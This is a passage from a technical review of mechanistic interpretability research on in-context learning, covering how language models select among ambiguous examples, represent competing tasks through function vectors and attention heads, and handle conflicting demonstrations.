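Routing helped in 146 settings and content in 56, only three of which showed no benefit from routing. Content often helped in Gemma-2 9B but rarely in the largest model of either family. These counts include only gains above the threshold, so they don't show that contextualised values sometimes made the vector worse.

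On ordinary tasks, the contribution from routing reached the threshold in 37 of 90 settings and the contribution from content in 17. In 48 settings, neither did. When all the examples are equally informative, choosing between them helps a model less.

Contextualisation changes the content of the function vector. With the routing held fixed, vectors built from isolated and contextualised values had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.75 to 0.98. On ordinary tasks, the similarity was usually above 0.9 at 3 shots and fell as prompts grew longer. On ambiguous tasks, contextualised values generally moved the vector closer to the one built from prompts containing only identifying examples, but this did not reliably raise injection accuracy.

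### Fitting this with the earlier experiment

These results are compatible with the finding that contextualisation alters identifying examples. Bakalova and colleagues replaced both the keys and the values of the altered examples with unaltered ones, and accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. If reading ambiguous examples first changes the key of "reflect: reflected" so that it matches the query better, the replacement would have removed that advantage. The altered representation would then matter largely because it attracts attention.

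Wang and colleagues plotted the keys of the function-vector head with the strongest effect in Gemma-2 2B in two dimensions. The keys of ambiguous and identifying examples largely overlapped in the isolated version, but in the intact model they formed separate groups, with the identifying keys closer to the queries.

The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. The test in which accuracy fell from 90% to 46% measured accuracy on the full prompt, not injection accuracy, and nobody appears to have repeated it with only the keys altered. In Gemma-2 2B, content also helped in 13 of the 30 ambiguous settings, so altered values may account for part of the drop.

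Averages over many heads can also hide differences between them. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models and found that some support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. More attention to an identifying example might therefore help in one head and hurt in another. A head that suppresses the correct answer in one task can also support it in another.

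### What shapes the query

The match depends on the query as well as the keys. The query at the last position could depend on the examples, the test input or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues altered the prompt, either by using examples from an unrelated task or by changing the test input. They then took the query from the last position of each altered prompt and put it into the original run.

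On most ambiguous tasks, changing the examples did more harm than changing the test input. It shifted attention from identifying examples towards ambiguous ones, and injection accuracy fell sharply. Changing the test input mostly reduced the total attention to examples without changing which ones received the most. In one 10-shot case from Wang and colleagues' slides, injection accuracy was 52% with the original query, 39% after a change to the test input and 19% after a change to the examples.

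Capitalisation was the only task in which changing the test input disturbed the choice of examples more and caused the larger loss in injection accuracy. This is probably because the test input itself shows which examples are relevant. A lower-case word such as "indigo" looks like the inputs of the identifying examples, while the inputs of the ambiguous examples, such as "Jupiter", already start with a capital. In the tense task, the form of "swim" is no more like that of "make", an identifying example, than that of "let", an ambiguous one.

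The capitalisation exception is also evidence that noise doesn't fully explain why replacing all the examples does more damage on the other tasks than replacing the test input. Replacing the examples changes far more tokens and so may add more noise, but if that were the whole explanation, it should have done more damage on capitalisation too.

Ordinary tasks differed in what the query depended on. It depended more on the test input for capitals and more on the examples for the past tense. In some settings, either source alone was enough.

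### Examples of a different mapping

Wang and colleagues next asked whether the query depends on the task the examples show or only on the kinds of words in them. In Gemma-2 2B, they kept the test input but changed the examples' mapping by pairing each input with itself, pairing each output with itself, or reversing the pairs. In the tense task, for example, "make: made" became "make: make", "made: made" or "made: make". They then put the resulting queries into the original prompts.

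Attention and injection accuracy often stayed within a few points of the original results, and injection accuracy was sometimes slightly higher. This is surprising for pairs like "make: make", because they show copying, the competing interpretation of the task. A query from a prompt about copying could still direct attention to the examples that rule copying out.

The last position may therefore favour "make: made" without the model first identifying the task as the past tense. A query that broadly fits the vocabulary and format may be enough, with the keys marking the useful examples. The selection would then depend partly on surface matching. Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and suggest that the query only has to fall within a suitable region of the model's activations.

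On most tasks, the model still relies on how inputs and outputs are paired. The test replaced only the query, so the original examples still supplied their own keys and values, including the information that "make" becomes "made". When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values with those of wrongly paired examples, the model failed on four of five tasks.

### A simplified model with the same preference

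Many theories of in-context learning use linear regression, where the task is to predict a number from a list of other numbers. For a single layer of simplified attention without a softmax, the best prediction is

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where x is the test input, η is a constant, and each example counts according to the similarity between its input xᵢ and x. This differs from what Wang and colleagues found in most ambiguous tasks, where the heads favour examples that identify the task. They therefore analysed a model that chooses between two distinct tasks.

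The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs, two possible outputs (1 and −1) and two tasks that disagree on at least some inputs. Each prompt contains between 1 and n examples, drawn at random and labelled correctly. In the model, one flexible function turns each example into a vector, a single softmax attention head combines these vectors, and a second flexible function produces the answer from the combined vector and the test input. Training minimises the squared error plus two penalties, which discourage long example vectors and abrupt changes in the answer when the combined vector changes.

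According to the theorem, any best solution that beats guessing produces the same vector from all identifying examples of the same task, and this vector works like a function vector for any test input. In a mixed prompt, the solution also gives ambiguous examples less attention than identifying ones.

The proof shows that the penalties favour opposite vectors of equal length for the two tasks, with answers changing linearly between them. An ambiguous example on its own should lead to an answer halfway between the tasks, so its vector must differ from both task vectors. Because attention weights sum to one, any weight on that example in a mixed prompt would move the combined vector away from the correct task vector. The best solution therefore gives ambiguous examples no attention.

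Gemma-2 2B falls well short of this ideal. In the 10-shot tense prompts, about 36% of its attention to examples went to ambiguous ones. The theorem describes the best possible solution but doesn't show that training finds it. It also allows infinitely large attention scores, which real models can't have. Finally, it treats ambiguous examples as neutral because its inputs are random, but a prompt with many unchanging verbs could be evidence for copying.

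The simplified model has no contextualisation, since each example's vector and attention score depend only on that example and the test input. It can explain why the keys of isolated examples already receive different amounts of attention, but not why the difference grows when information can pass between the examples.

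## Rival tasks represented at the same time

In the 10-shot verb prompts, about a third of Gemma-2 2B's attention to the examples goes to pairs like "let: let", so some evidence for copying reaches the last position along with evidence for the past tense. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how a model handles rival tasks. It might blend them into one weighted mixture, or represent them separately and let them compete until one wins. Or it might start with information relevant to many tasks and use the examples to remove what is irrelevant to the current one.

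### Attention heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* describes attention heads whose outputs, decoded into words, name the task. To decode a head, the researchers compared its output with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, and listed the tokens whose vectors were most similar to it.

A head counted as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts, its top ten tokens included at least one from a list of words describing the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" after both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". It gives "companies" after "The company that produces Mini E is".

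These criteria are loose, and the choice of words is partly subjective. The researchers therefore had three other language models write the word lists and found similar heads. The method can still miss tasks that have no simple name.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. The heads that produce function vectors overlap much less. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and compared the 20 most important heads for each. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Lexical task heads and function-vector heads are largely different heads, so the two results are compatible.

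The researchers tested whether lexical task heads affect the answer by taking the heads' average outputs from informative prompts, scaling them up and inserting them into prompts that contained only a test input, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have this effect. So for some tasks, most of the information about what to do must come from elsewhere, such as the function vector.

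### Stronger signals with more examples

Both the number of lexical task heads and the strength of their outputs rise as a prompt gains examples. In 14 of 17 tasks, one or the other was positively correlated with accuracy across prompts of different lengths. This is weak evidence on its own, because accuracy also rises with the number of examples, so anything else that grows with prompt length would correlate with it too.

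A repair experiment gives better evidence. On prompts that the model had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages of their outputs on successful prompts. This fixed some of the failures. It also made more "retrieval heads", whose decoded outputs contain the answer itself, produce the correct answer. Lexical task heads therefore seem to guide other heads towards the right fact about the test input.

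The repair shows that a strong enough signal for the right task can correct an answer, but it doesn't show that a weak signal caused the original mistake. The signal can also be too strong. In a programming test, moderately amplifying the heads for "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but amplifying them further made it repeat the word "Python".

### The missile prompt

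The researchers used these heads to study the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", which the model completed with "America" instead of "Dodge". They built prompts that all contained the misleading missile example but tested different products. The control prompts tested the same products with the same number of examples, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google".

When the prompt included the missile example, fewer heads represented the intended task (product to producer), and their outputs were weaker. The heads for the rival task (product to country) were more active than in the control prompts. The researchers concluded that the ambiguous example activates a competing task and weakens the signal for the intended one, though they call the analysis exploratory.

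This result has a simpler explanation. The missile prompts contain a country's name, while the controls contain a company's name. A head that responds to any mention of a country would be more active in the missile prompts, whether or not the model represented a rival task.

A second experiment, with lists of numbers, avoids this problem. The intended task is to pick the even number:

| Prompt | Examples | Readings that fit both examples | Accuracy |
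|---|---|---|---|
| Control | [2, 5] → 2; [3, 4] → 4 | Even number | 94% |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2; [4, 3] → 4 | Even number, first number | 0% |

The two prompts contain the same numbers and differ only in the order of one pair. The ambiguous prompt again had a weaker signal for the intended task and a stronger one for the rival task, "first number". Since the numbers are the same, this difference must come from how the inputs relate to the outputs.

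"First number" fits the ambiguous prompt as well as the even-number task does, so the 0% is not really a failure. The score suggests a strong default toward choosing by position rather than evenness. The words decoded for the even-number task were less clear than "cities" or "opposite". They included "pair", "two" and "duo", which could describe a list of two numbers.

Neither experiment shows that the rival heads caused the wrong answer. Showing that would require switching off the country heads in the missile prompts and checking whether the model answered "Dodge" again.

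### One wrong example among seven right ones

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied a more direct conflict, in which one example contradicts the others. In one task, four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models had to infer an arithmetic operation from examples. In the other, they had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The models could do neither task without examples.

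A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 points in arithmetic. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. If each example multiplied the odds by 20, as "make: made" does in the invented numbers for the verb prompt, seven correct examples and one corrupted one would give odds of 64 million to 1 for the right operation.

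When the corrupted example made Qwen3-4B change a correct arithmetic answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operation 81% of the time. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figure was 71%.

The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect each operation. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operation, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The model's preference for an answer appeared only in late layers. The researchers also changed the prompt to ask for the operation itself. With no corrupted examples, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 in one late layer. With one corrupted example, this fell to 0.39, and the probability of the wrong operation rose from zero to 0.22.

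Disabling a few attention heads improved performance by more than 10%. Some were earlier heads that attended too strongly to particular positions in the prompt, and others were late heads whose support for the correct answer dropped sharply when one example was wrong. This fits the idea that two rules remain available until late layers select one, sometimes the wrong one. However, a corrupted example contradicts the right rule, unlike an ambiguous example such as "let: let", which is consistent with it.

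### Several tasks in one prediction

A model can give substantial probability to the answers of several tasks at once when it predicts the next token. Xiong, Cai and colleagues call this task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks in random order, with 20 examples of each task. In one set of prompts, the examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, English, French or Spanish, and the test input was a new addition problem such as "91 + 83".

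In all four sets of tasks, every model assigned noticeable probability to the answers for at least two tasks. For one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. These figures come from a single prediction, not from an average over prompts in which the model chose different tasks.

Each task had supplied a quarter of the examples, so the probabilities matched the mix only roughly. Given equal numbers of examples for naming a country's capital, naming its continent and capitalising its name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital. On another set, all three models gave almost no probability to the task of giving a word's last letter, which may have been too hard for them.

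Xiong and colleagues tested versions of Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six number tasks at once, such as doubling, squaring and adding one. Larger versions generally ranked more of the six correct answers among their top six, and the probabilities they gave those answers more closely matched each task's share of the examples.

The team tested whether this ability requires training on mixed prompts by training a small model on prompts that each showed only one task, such as giving the second or the sixth character of a string. They then gave it prompts that mixed examples of those two tasks. The model's probabilities closely followed the mix, with about half on each answer when the examples were evenly split.

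This is hard to explain as ordinary belief updating. In the model's training, all the examples in a prompt shared one task and contained no errors. Under that assumption, a prompt with two tasks is impossible, so Bayes' rule is undefined. If the model instead allowed for occasional errors, then given 36 examples of one task and 24 of another, it should assign almost all the probability to the majority task, not 60%. The small model behaved more as if it were counting the examples of each task.

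Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer could work this way. In their construction, separate heads apply each task to each example and check whether the result matches the example's output. The network then averages each task's matches and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers. For a verb prompt with seven ambiguous examples and three identifying ones, this method would count ten matches for the past tense and seven for copying, so the past tense would get the most weight but copying would still get a large share. The proof doesn't establish that trained models use this method.

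Task superposition largely disappears after the first generated token, when the model tends to continue with a single task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". Their prompts also differ from ambiguous ones because each example generally belonged to one task, and no single task fitted all of them. Spreading probability across the tasks is sensible with such prompts, since the next line could belong to any of them.

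### Blending task vectors

Xiong and colleagues looked for a blend inside Llama-3 8B by extracting task vectors from prompts with different mixtures of examples. The vector for an evenly mixed prompt lay roughly midway between the vectors for the separate tasks. They then built artificial blends,

V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the vectors for two tasks and λ sets the mix. Inserting V into a prompt without examples made the model give probability to both tasks' answers. But irrelevant answers also gained probability, and the results followed λ less closely than they followed the mix of examples in real prompts. As the team acknowledged, blending vectors therefore can't fully explain superposition. Wang and colleagues suggest that their weighted sum of example vectors may be part of the mechanism.

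The clearest evidence for blending comes from small transformers. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences from a few hidden tasks, such as rolls of differently loaded dice. They found that the activations h at a given position were approximately

h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average activation at that position, θₖ is the vector for task k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to one. They closely matched the probability that Bayes' rule would give each task.

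The team then replaced the weights with randomly chosen ones, and the networks' predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of the tasks' predictions. For the dice, the KL divergence between the networks' predictions and this mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This is good evidence that the networks blend the tasks, because a network that selected one task would not respond to a weight of 0.4 by giving that task's prediction 40% of the weight in its output.

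The evidence from pretrained language models is only observational. Yan and colleagues applied the same analysis to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using persona statements from the data used in Bigelow and colleagues' belief-updating study. With three possible personas, the weight on the persona in the prompt rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The team did not test whether changing these weights would change the model's answers.

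*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that task representations accumulate evidence from several examples, but a form that still works when moved to another context appears only sporadically. The models remained sensitive to broad differences between tasks throughout the prompt. These findings complicate the idea of a blend of tasks that shifts smoothly with each example.

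### Removing information about other tasks

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that a model's activations contain information for many possible tasks, and that examples help mainly by removing the information the intended task doesn't need. Without examples, a model given "Donald Trump, label:" is more likely to answer "President" than "Male", even if the user wanted the person's gender.

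In one experiment, researchers inserted a filter at the last position of prompts without examples that let through only a few directions of the activations. They trained the filter on correct answers but left the model unchanged. In Llama 3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, a filter that kept at most two directions greatly improved accuracy on sentiment classification. The model must therefore already have had the relevant information, mixed with other information that interfered.

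Ordinary examples seem to have a similar effect. As Cho and colleagues added examples to prompts without the filter, a growing share of the variation in the later layers' activations lay in the directions the filter had kept. This share levelled off at about the same number of examples as accuracy did. Instructions also improved accuracy but hardly raised this share, so they probably work by a different mechanism.

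The team then looked for "denoising heads", attention heads whose removal reduces this share. The table shows average accuracy on six classification datasets with eight examples. A "missing label" means that no example has the correct answer for the test input as its label, so the model can't copy it.

| Model | Labels in the examples | All heads | Without denoising heads | Without the same number of random heads |
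|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Ordinary | 71.0% | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Missing label | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | Ordinary | 77.6% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | Missing label | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 74.0% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Missing label | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |

Denoising heads mattered most when copying was impossible. The search for these heads covered only some layers of the two larger models, which may explain why removing the heads had a smaller effect there.

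The account fails for tasks that give each input its own output. No filter improved on the unfiltered model at naming a country's capital, but a filter did help with naming a person's profession. Many people share a profession, so the model can discard most of what distinguishes them. A capital identifies its country, so the output keeps all the information in the input.

This limits what removal can explain about the verb prompts. Copying gives every word a different output, and the past tense nearly does. The same is true of capitalisation, and largely of translation and converting Chinese characters. Removal is more relevant to prompts such as the film and restaurant reviews used by Si and colleagues, where a model could discard the topic and keep the sentiment, or the reverse.

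### Telling the accounts apart

The missile experiment is consistent with both competition and removal. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" might activate the country task, or it might merely fail to remove country information that "Bluesmobile" had already activated. Either would make the signal for the country task stronger than after "Gmail: Google". Measuring the signal with no examples would help to separate the two explanations. If the missile example raises the signal above that baseline, the example is adding a rival task. If the signal stays at the baseline and falls only in the control prompts, removal is the better explanation.

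Researchers could test whether a model blends tasks or represents them as separate, competing signals by adding an example that fits both tasks, such as "let: let" for copying and the past tense. The example could strengthen both signals if they are separate, but in a blend whose weights add up to one, the signal for one task can grow only if another shrinks. The final probabilities are less informative than the activations, because the output layer can turn a gradual change in the activations into a sudden change of answer.

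Switching off the attention heads that represent the rival task would test whether competition causes the error. If it does, the model should answer "Dodge" again, even without a stronger signal for the producer task. Jiao, Wang and Hu ran a similar test by removing heads, but they chose heads for their sensitivity to corruption, not because the heads represented a particular rule.

The accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. A model could blend evidence from the examples in its middle layers, remove some irrelevant information, and select one answer in its late layers. The verb prompts of Bakalova and colleagues would be good for testing this, because researchers could compare the signals for copying and the past tense when the model answers correctly and when it doesn't.
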